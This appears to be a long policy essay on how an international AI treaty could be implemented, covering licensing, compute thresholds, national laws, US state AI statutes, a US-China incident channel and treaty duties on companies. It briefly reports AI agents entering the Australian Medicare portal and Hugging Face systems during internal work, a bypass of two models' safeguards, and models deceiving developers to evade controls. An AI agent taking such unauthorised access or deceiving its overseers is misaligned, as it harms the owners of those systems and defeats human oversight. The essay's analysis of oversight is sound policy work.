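The import ban would be much harder to apply to AI. An aircraft lands at an airport with its registration painted on the side, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. Certified countries could more easily block paid online access to such models and stop exporting chips to uncertified countries, but neither measure would keep out models whose weights anyone can download.

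### Who requires approval now

China comes closest to requiring prior approval. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose public generative AI service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials test the service and can delay its launch, so in practice the filing works much like a licence. The administration said that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

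The Chinese tests concentrate on illegal and politically unwelcome content. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, and they do not require permission to train a model. Beijing could use the same offices to carry out an AI treaty, but it would need new tests and controls that apply much earlier in a model's development.

The European Union and the United States have both used compute thresholds without requiring approval. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts the thresholds at 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Under the EU law, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the threshold, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers that break these rules, but they do not need permission to train or release a model. The American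 order required only reports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough cyber ability to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Google and Microsoft had already agreed to provide access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

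Trump's AI executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so an American licence would need another legal basis, most likely an act of Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

The US government has shown it can stop a model without a licensing law. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability*. The episode raised questions about the government's evidence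 and how anyone could review the decision. A licensing law could at least state the grounds for suspension in advance and give the company a right of appeal.

In September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Australia, Canada and Germany, called for mandatory testing before deployment. The American and Chinese leaders did not sign.

### Objections to licensing

Compute thresholds become outdated quickly, and Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulators may not agree on how to count the compute used. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and later training to improve its reasoning makes up 20% of the total, the top of Ball and Ramakrishnan's range for 2025. The total is then 1.125 × 10^26 FLOP, so the run needs a licence under a 10^26 threshold only if the later training counts. Regulators would also have to decide whether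 to include failed runs and the compute used to generate training data with other models.

If countries used different counting rules, developers could choose the country whose rule suited them best. States parties could agree on one rule, though they would have to revise it often. The spending trigger would need fewer changes, because the list of companies that spend billions on AI changes more slowly than their training methods.

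Licensing is also difficult because models can become more capable after training. The o1 model does better when it has more time to answer a question, and a developer can connect a model to new tools or run hundreds of copies together. A regulator that approved only the training run would have assessed something weaker than the system in use. Regulators could require a new assessment after each major change, and a condition on release would help with products sold to the public. But OpenAI's agents got into the Australian Medicare portal and Hugging Face's systems during internal work, before any release. A licence would have to apply to internal use as well to cover incidents like these, which is a good argument for licensing the company.

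Large developers might welcome licensing because it keeps competitors out. When Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, critics accused OpenAI of seeking protection from smaller rivals. A high licensing threshold would address much of this concern. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a $1 billion threshold would spare start-ups, and Belfield expects compliance to cost little compared with a frontier training run.

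Neither point removes the risk that the regulator comes to depend on the companies it regulates, since they know far more about their models than officials do. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in five months and killed 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did. Foreign regulators could act because they had kept the power to overrule an American certificate in an emergency. An AI treaty with mutual recognition of licences should preserve that power.

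Some regulators are also too weak to enforce the licences they issue. In ICAO's audits, countries averaged 74% on licensing and certification, 63% on surveillance and 57% on resolving safety problems. The gap was widest in West and Central Africa, where countries scored 83% on their aviation laws but only 36% on resolving problems. Weak enforcement matters less for AI at first, because the leading developers work in countries with capable civil services. It would matter more if developers moved their training to countries that had copied a model law but hired hardly any inspectors. The United States government has the expertise to run a licensing system but does not want one.

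Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia thinks governments can prevent harm without licensing. According to Biometric Update's account of his November 2026 paper, he accepts that releasing a capable enough model can create danger before anyone commits an offence, but he would impose extra duties only where a model has serious cyber abilities and its release would foreseeably expose others to them. The developer would confidentially notify a regulator, assess and reduce the risks, and give different users different levels of access. It would repeat the assessment after updates or failures of its safeguards. He warns that broader requirements before release would burden small developers and delay legitimate security research.

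Governments could probably accept a treaty based on Fusco's approach more easily than one based on licences. The Chemical Weapons Convention works largely through declarations, and the American voluntary scheme could become a notification duty without much new machinery. Notification would suit a treaty meant to give governments early warning and make companies take precautions. But if states agreed to cap training, they would need a regulator that could refuse permission, because a government that only receives notices may learn that a training run is too large only after it has started.

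## Do states pass and enforce the national laws that treaties require?

Each state party to an AI treaty would need an implementing law, whether the treaty relied on licences or on notices to a regulator. Weapons treaties have depended on such laws for decades, and many governments have been slow to pass them. CBW Events, which reports on diplomatic meetings about chemical and biological weapons, describes a treaty without effective implementation as "essentially just a declaration of intent".

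### How many countries have chemical weapons laws

Every year the OPCW asks the states parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention which laws they have passed. Since 2013 it has compared their answers with a list of "initial measures", the minimum for a country that has neither chemical weapons nor plants it must declare. The country's law must define the treaty's terms, control the listed chemicals and record trade in them, ban what the treaty bans, set penalties, and apply to the country's nationals abroad. The country must also set up a national authority and give its ministries the power to issue detailed regulations.

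On 31 July 2025, 130 of the 193 parties had laws that covered the whole list, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Another 36 had laws that covered part of it, and 27 had reported no law. Naming a national authority was easier, and every party except Somalia had done so.

By February 2003, nearly six years after the convention entered into force, only 82 parties, or 55%, had told the OPCW anything about their laws. The states parties agreed on an action plan that October. At that time, about a third reported laws covering all the key areas, according to the blog post *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). The OPCW used older criteria then, so the 2003 figure is only roughly comparable with the later ones. The table also draws on OPCW (2021), OPCW (2022) and OPCW (2024).

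| Year of report | Parties with complete laws | Share of all parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Not comparable | About a third |
| 2013 | 107 | 57% |
| 2021 | 118 | 61% |
| 2022 | 122 | 63% |
| 2024 | 128 | 66% |
| 2025 | 130 | 67% |

Since 2013 the total has grown by about two countries a year. At that pace the remaining 63 would finish in the late 2050s.

The figures may also overstate compliance, because governments report on themselves. In 2025, 57 parties did not answer the OPCW's request, and it generally left their status unchanged. Only nine of the 27 countries without a reported law replied. Most of the 27 have told the OPCW at some point that they were working on a draft, but some drafts have been stalled for years. The count also covers only legislation, so a country with a complete law but no inspectors receives the top rating.

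The missing laws matter less for chemical weapons than one might expect from the totals, because the largest chemical producers, including the United States, China, Germany, Japan and India, passed theirs long ago. The same would probably be true of AI, since so few countries have a frontier developer.

States may also need to update their national laws when a treaty changes. The Novichok nerve agents joined the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists on 7 June 2020, and the change bound every party. Five years later, only 82 parties had brought it into national law or had laws that needed no amendment. Another 12 were working on it, and 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention.

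The delay between a change to a treaty and the matching change in national law depends partly on how the country wrote its law. If the law refers to the convention's lists, it can change when they do. If parliament copied the lists into the statute, somebody has to amend the statute whenever the lists change. An AI law that fixed a limit of 10^26 FLOP would need amending each time the states parties lowered the limit. A law that referred to "the limit in force under the treaty" would not, though some constitutions restrict how far a parliament can hand such decisions to an international body.

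### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

A country with no industry of its own can still matter if suppliers use it to get around other countries' laws. For example, from the late 1980s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, and his associates sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from a Dutch company in the 1970s. For the Libyan order, the group bought parts from private firms in several countries, and some of those firms may not have known what they were making.

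| Country | What private suppliers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Scomi Precision Engineering made centrifuge parts, which it said it believed were for the oil and gas industry | Police found no offence by the company, and Malaysia passed a general export control law only in 2010 |
| United Arab Emirates | B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, handled orders and shipments through Dubai | Malaysia detained him without trial from 2004 to 2008 |
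| Switzerland | The engineer Urs Tinner supervised the work in Malaysia | A court sentenced him in 2012 to no more time than he had already spent in custody |
| South Africa | An engineering firm built pipework to feed uranium gas through the centrifuges | Two engineers pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences |

In October 2003 the American, British, German and Italian governments had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. A. Q. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

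The Non-Proliferation Treaty barely covered this case. Pakistan had never joined it, and its safeguards apply to nuclear material, which an aluminium tube made in a Malaysian workshop does not contain. The UN Security Council responded on 28 April 2004 with Resolution 1540, adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Chapter VII allows the Council to bind every UN member, so no country had to ratify the resolution. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for it.

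Resolution 1540 bars every state from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to pass and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire, transport or use such weapons, or to help or finance someone who does. A company counts as a non-state actor if it does any of this without a state's lawful authority. States must also control related materials through accounting, physical security, border checks and export controls that cover transit, brokering and finance.

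The Council gave governments six months to report on what they had done. By mid-2008, more than four years later, 155 had sent a first report. Seventeen had still never sent one by the Council's 2016 review, and fewer than ten by its 2022 review. These reviews found the most progress on bans on nuclear and chemical weapons, which other treaties already required, and less on securing biological materials, on missiles and other means of delivery, on financing, and on enforcement in general.

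The committee that oversees the resolution has only a small group of experts. It helps governments draft laws and visits countries that invite it, but it does not rank countries or punish those that do nothing. The resolution's mandate now runs until November 2032, 28 years after the first deadline.

Resolution 1540 thus bound states without needing each one's consent, but it did not ensure that they would make the effort to carry it out. The Security Council could use the same method to oblige all 193 UN members to regulate their AI companies, provided that neither the United States nor China used its veto. In 2004, some governments objected that the Council was making general laws without clear authority under the Charter. An AI resolution from the five permanent members, two of which host nearly all the leading developers, would face the same objection.

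### When a bad review costs money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. It has 40 recommendations, which more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow. Teams of officials from other countries examine each country's or territory's laws and then, separately, what the laws achieve, for instance whether prosecutors win cases and recover money.

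The FATF publishes two lists three times a year. Countries on the "grey list" have serious gaps and have agreed to a plan with deadlines for closing them. The "black list" is for the worst cases, and North Korea and Iran have been on it for years. Foreign banks respond to a listing by asking more questions, charging more, or closing accounts. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when it joins the grey list.

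The Financial Action Task Force put Pakistan on its grey list in June 2018. Pakistan's parliament passed more than a dozen laws on money laundering and terrorist finance in 2020 alone, and the country left the list in October 2022. Pakistan had faced no comparable consequences in 2004, when it pardoned the nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan within a day of his confession to sharing nuclear technology abroad.

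The FATF judged in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% ten years earlier. The share of countries with complete chemical weapons laws rose by only ten percentage points between 2013 and 2025. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but a public list backed by banks seems to get parliaments to pass laws faster than an annual questionnaire does. The FATF has had less success in practice, and most countries still get poor marks for how well their banks and businesses prevent money laundering.

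The lists also work badly on the strongest countries. In 2016 the FATF's evaluators failed the United States on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The United States has never been on the grey list, and a bank that avoided American customers would hurt itself more than it hurt the United States. An AI body that listed countries with weak rules would have the same difficulty, since it would have to list the country most customers buy their AI from.

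### What a constitution allows

Sometimes a government wants to carry out a treaty but its constitution hinders it. The leading American case on the Chemical Weapons Convention involved Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania who found out that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, ordered another chemical online, and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, and the friend burned her thumb.

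Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the criminal ban in the 1998 implementing law, which covers almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical. She pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices voted to overturn her conviction, but for different reasons.

The American constitution leaves ordinary assaults to the states. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that a court should not read a federal law as covering such crimes unless Congress has clearly said so. Because Congress had not done so here, he did not decide whether it had the power to punish Bond. Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would have held the law unconstitutional in a case like this one.

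Their disagreement goes back to *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). In that case, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, though lower courts had rejected a similar law that rested on no treaty. On that reading, a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. The majority in *Bond* did not revisit that decision, and a future court could still narrow it.

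This limit should matter little for frontier AI. A company that spends billions on a model and sells access in every state is engaged in interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without any treaty. *Bond* mainly shows that implementing laws need careful drafting. If a law banned "any harmful use of AI", prosecutors might charge someone over a fake photograph of a neighbour, and a court would then read the law narrowly. A law that named large training runs and the companies behind them would avoid this problem.

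In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme. Congress could pay California to inspect data centres for a treaty, but could not order it to. Canada's federal parliament is more restricted. Under a 1937 decision, it cannot pass laws on provincial matters merely because Canada has signed a treaty about them.

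### The Council of Europe's choice

The only binding international treaty on AI lets each government decide how to treat companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part in the talks, and some of them wanted the convention to cover only the public sector, while the EU and many campaigners wanted it to cover companies too.

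Under the compromise in Article 3, each party must apply the convention to AI used by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It files a declaration stating whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change that declaration at any time.

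Under the first option, national law passes the convention's duties on to companies, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The EU could do much of this through its AI Act. The second option is far looser, since a government could claim that existing consumer law or voluntary guidance is appropriate. Other parties could question that choice at the convention's regular meetings, but the convention has no inspectors or court of its own.

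Article 3 also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. The convention would therefore not cover most training runs, or much of the internal use in which OpenAI's agent reached the Australian Medicare portal.

The terms of Article 3 are flexible, and more than a dozen governments and the EU signed the convention within the first year, including Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States under President Biden. No government had ratified it by the first anniversary. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

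### What American developers must tell their government

No U.S. federal statute requires frontier developers to report on their models. U.S. states have moved first on AI regulation, Keith (2026) reported in early December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

| State law | Whom it covers | What they must do | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
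| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, send the state summaries of the risks of internal use, and protect whistleblowers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers, on nearly the same thresholds | Publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours |
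| Illinois, HB 3773, in force since January 2026 | Employers that use AI in hiring and other decisions about staff | Avoid discriminatory effects and tell workers that they use AI | None |

California's law is the most important for now, because most of the leading American developers are based there. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that handles earthquakes and wildfires.

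The law defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that enters a foreign government's website and reads some files does not obviously fit any of these categories.

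Other US states have tried and failed to pass AI safety laws. Utah's HB 286 would have given developers 15 days to report safety incidents to a state office. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws since December 2025, when an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. It has also put forward a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, so the California law still applies.

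A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal duty for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original text would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand.

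According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of work in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November. Trahan may go ahead without him, because the Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and take control in January. The Democrats would still need President Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

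### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The lack of a federal reporting law already affects an international agreement. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the US and Chinese texts and shows that their wording is nearly the same, except that the Chinese text uses "AI" where the US text uses "super intelligence".

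Neither text defines "incident". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would need domestic rules requiring the major companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

Suppose an American developer's agent breaks into a Chinese provincial health portal during internal testing, much as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, and reads some files without damaging anything. For the news to reach Beijing through the channel, each of these steps has to work:

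1. **The developer notices.** OpenAI recorded the Medicare intrusion only when its security team reviewed past runs, up to 54 days later.
2. **The developer tells an American official.** No federal law requires it. California's 15 days would start at discovery, but only if the intrusion counted as a critical safety incident, which is doubtful.
3. **The report reaches Washington.** California may pass a report to the federal government, but nothing obliges it to.
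4. **Washington tells Beijing.** Officials would have to decide that the event was serious enough, and that telling a rival about it would not reveal how the agent got in.

The developer could bypass this process and call the White House, and after the summer of 2026 a large one probably would. But the company would then decide what the United States government knows, and therefore what information goes through the channel. A law would have to require developers to monitor their agents closely as well as report what they find, because a strict deadline alone would not be enough. Even if New York's 72-hour rule had applied to the Medicare case, the report could still have come 57 days after the intrusion.

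China has a little more law and administration in place. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. The rules mainly concern breaches and failures of the operator's own systems, so they may not cover an agent that gets into someone else's. But a government office already receives these reports and can demand more.

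Nuclear power shows how a treaty and national law can work together. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, which the Soviet Union did not announce until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation, states negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within months. It requires a government to notify others of a dangerous release that may cross borders, including one from a private operator under its jurisdiction. The United States could meet that duty because its regulator already required plant operators to call within an hour of declaring an emergency. The AI channel commits governments to notify each other, but no national rule requires AI developers to report to their own government first.

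American experts also disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The health portal case would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A high threshold would be easier to agree on, but it would exclude smaller incidents that both governments could learn from before a serious one occurs.

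By mid-November the channel was still not working. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed the emergency mechanism in September, and that the United States and China had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said they would use the summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other.

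Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own summary when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

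After the talks, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would check it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

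The military promise is easier to keep than the guardrails on companies, at least in law, because each president commands his own armed forces. The guardrails would need a legal basis in both countries. China's regulators could probably impose them under existing powers. In the United States, the president can attach conditions to government contracts and chip exports, and in June 2026 his officials made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models. But Congress would have to pass a law to create a general duty to report incidents.

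Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the trade truce will take up much of their time. Without a new law, they could settle the channel's practical questions there, including who answers the phone, what counts as an incident and how each side protects what it learns. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September summit produced. A bill requiring American developers to report their agents' intrusions would not depend on the relationship, and the new Congress could take it up in January.

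## Can a treaty place obligations directly on companies?

Without an American reporting law, the US government can tell the Chinese government only about the AI incidents that developers choose to mention. A treaty could avoid this problem by directly obliging developers to report incidents. Lawyers disagree about how far companies can owe duties under international law, but a few treaties already place duties on them or come close to it. Those that work rely on a court that all the members accept, or on something the company needs, such as uranium, a mining site or entry to a port.

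### Can a company break international law?

On the traditional view, companies are not subjects of international law. A company may break a national law that carries out a treaty, but only a government can break the treaty itself. Vázquez (2005), in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*, argues that this view is still mostly accurate. The 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials, for example, requires governments to make bribery a crime for companies. He reads even the Warsaw Convention of 1929, which provides that an airline "shall be liable" to injured passengers, as binding only governments. On this reading, their courts have to apply the rule, and the airline owes the money under national law.

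Vázquez accepts a few exceptions, chiefly war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour. After the Second World War, tribunals at Nuremberg tried managers of IG Farben, Krupp and Flick but had no power to try the companies. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon did convict a company, fining the publisher of the newspaper *Al-Akhbar* €6,000 for contempt after the paper had exposed people it described as witnesses.

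The opposing view is that states make international law and can give duties to anyone they choose. Vázquez agrees that nothing in legal theory prevents this, but before treating a duty as direct, he looks for a clear statement in the treaty or an international body that can enforce the rule against the company. Managers only have to follow the law of the countries where they work if the duty is indirect, but under a direct duty an international body could penalise the company, and states might create that body after the event.

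Courts have since differed on whether to allow suits against companies for breaches of international law. In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), the US Supreme Court barred suits against foreign companies under a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over such breaches. In *Nevsun Resources v. Araya* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed Eritrean workers to sue a Canadian mining company over alleged forced labour. A five-to-four majority thought it was not obvious that customary international law exempts companies. Nevsun settled before any court decided whether it does.

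In *Horizontal Human Rights Law* (Opinio Juris, 2007), the law professor John Knox described a middle position, picturing private duties in human rights law as a pyramid. At the base, governments promise to protect people from one another and decide for themselves what that requires. Above that, a treaty specifies the private duty but leaves governments to enforce it. Near the top are the few duties that international law places on people directly, such as the duty not to commit genocide, and international courts enforce some of these. Knox thinks anyone proposing a new direct duty should first show that an indirect one would be inadequate.

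A duty to report AI incidents might pass Knox's test, because an indirect duty would need a law that Congress has not passed. But a government that will not regulate its companies is unlikely to ratify a treaty that regulates them directly. Advocates of direct obligations therefore need a method that works on a company whose home state has not joined the treaty.

Another difficulty, according to Vázquez, is that governments would lose control over whether their companies comply with a treaty if an international body could punish those companies. Under an ordinary treaty, a government can change its own law or tell its companies to ignore the treaty, and then answer for the breach itself. Suppose an AI treaty capped training runs and a president secretly asked a developer to exceed the cap. The developer could safely agree under an indirect duty, but might face penalties abroad under a direct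 one. That risk would make the treaty stronger, but it would also make presidents less willing to sign it.

Without such a body, Vázquez expects companies to ignore the duty. States often keep unenforced promises to protect their reputation with about 190 other governments and avoid retaliation. A company is one of millions and has not agreed to the rule. Parella (2024), in *Enforcing International Law Against Corporations*, is more hopeful and examines how a company's stakeholders enforce international law against it. That pressure could affect AI developers, which depend on investors, large business customers and a small number of highly paid researchers. It would be weaker if a company's investors and customers all wanted it to train a larger model.

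### Euratom and the pallet from Lingen

The 1957 treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, goes furthest in binding companies. It covers any undertaking, public or private, in the territory of Euratom's members, which are now the members of the European Union. Article 78 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires anyone who runs a plant that makes or uses nuclear material to declare the plant's basic technical characteristics to the European Commission.

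Article 79 lets the Commission require operating records, and Article 81 gives its inspectors access "at all times" to places, data and people, as far as necessary for safeguards. If a company refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in. The Commission sets the detailed rules in regulations that bind companies without national legislation. The newest took effect on 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

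Euratom also formally owns plutonium and enriched uranium under Article 86, though Article 87 gives the companies that hold them an unlimited right to use and consume them. A separate Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. In practice companies negotiate the terms and the agency signs, but it can attach conditions. The European Commission's *94/285/Euratom* (1994) records that in January 1994 the agency approved a German utility's purchase of natural uranium on the condition that none of it came from the former Soviet republics of the Commonwealth of Independent States.

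The European Commission used its powers against a private company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), in 1990. ANF made reactor fuel at Lingen, in north-west Germany, and its parent company was in Richland, Washington. According to the Commission's *90/413/Euratom* (1990), workers left a pallet outside near the store for empty containers on 8 May and forgot it. The pallet held three boxes with about 147 kg of uranium, most of it enriched to 3.95%.

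Three days later another employee loaded the pallet onto a lorry with a shipment of empty containers. He saw the radioactivity labels, assumed the boxes were empty, and relabelled them. A cargo plane carried the boxes from Luxembourg to Seattle. On 15 May staff at Richland found the uranium during a routine radiation check, and ANF told the Commission the next day.

The shipment contained roughly 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifteenth of what the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. Euratom's general rules did not require advance notice of such a small export, but the Commission's special terms for the Lingen plant did. The Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert the uranium, but it found the company seriously negligent for exporting nuclear material without knowing it.

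Article 83 offers four sanctions:

1. A warning.
2. The loss of financial or technical help.
3. Up to four months under outside administrators.
4. The withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The European Commission thought a warning too mild and put the company under administration. Its decision appointing the administrators, *90/465/Euratom* (1990), records that the German government had agreed by letter on 15 August. The administrators could read any document, enter any office and give any instruction to managers or staff, but only on safeguards. Their term ran from 21 August to 21 December.

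ANF challenged the decision on 6 October. An appeal automatically suspends an Article 83 sanction, so the Commission asked the Court of Justice to enforce it immediately. The court agreed in *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1990) on 7 December, two weeks before the four-month term ended. ANF had received more than 350 consignments since 1979 and had returned the empty containers each time without such an error. It did not oppose completing the term. The court dismissed its challenge in 1993.

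Few companies have faced Article 83 since. In 2006 the Commission found that the operator of the British nuclear site at Sellafield had kept inadequate accounts, but did not find that any material had gone missing (European Commission, *2006/626/Euratom* (2006)). It repealed that decision in 2009 (European Commission, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010)). In 2021 it warned a nuclear research centre at a Portuguese university for late declarations and unreliable accounts (European Commission, *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021)).

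Euratom shows that a treaty body can discipline a private company and even manage part of its work. But its members share a court whose rulings their own judges apply, and they have handed over much more power than states normally do. Vázquez compares the European Union with the early United States, which gave its central government power over individuals because the states kept ignoring its demands. He doubts that ordinary treaty partners would do the same. The United States and China would probably find it hard to accept administrators in a frontier developer's offices, even if each government could veto the appointees.

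### Contracts for the deep seabed

Companies can also take on duties to an international body by contract. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's jurisdiction, as the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority controls access to them, and a private company needs both a contract with the Authority and a sponsoring state. The seabed chamber described the sponsoring state's duties in 2011.

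If a contractor commits serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, the Authority can suspend or end its contract. It can also impose fines. Companies can take disputes with the Authority to the seabed chamber in Hamburg, and all member states must enforce the chamber's decisions like judgments of their own highest courts. By 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts but none for commercial mining, because its members had not agreed on the rules for it.

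The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, wants to collect nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese from the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. It held exploration contracts through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. In 2021 Nauru used a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish the mining rules, but the deadline passed without them. In March 2025 the company announced that it would ask the United States for permission instead.

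The United States has never joined the convention. It has its own law on seabed mining, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it. The Metals Company applied through an American subsidiary within days, and filed a larger application in January 2026 after the government simplified the procedure. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no state may authorise mining of the international seabed on its own, and the Authority's council asked its legal experts to investigate whether contractors were meeting their obligations.

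The company could do this because the Authority controls the seabed only for countries that accept its control. The Authority can cancel the subsidiaries' contracts, but that is a weak threat to a group with an American permit for the same minerals. The convention's members still have some leverage over buyers. The convention forbids them to recognise mineral rights acquired outside the system, and the company has worked with a smelter in Japan, which is a member. An AI treaty that left out the United States would face the same problem with developers that already have American chips, money and staff.

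### Contracts for flu viruses

Under the World Health Organization's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, companies such as vaccine makers sign contracts to get samples of new flu strains, which national laboratories send to a WHO network. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because a foreign company was developing a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO members agreed on the framework in 2011.

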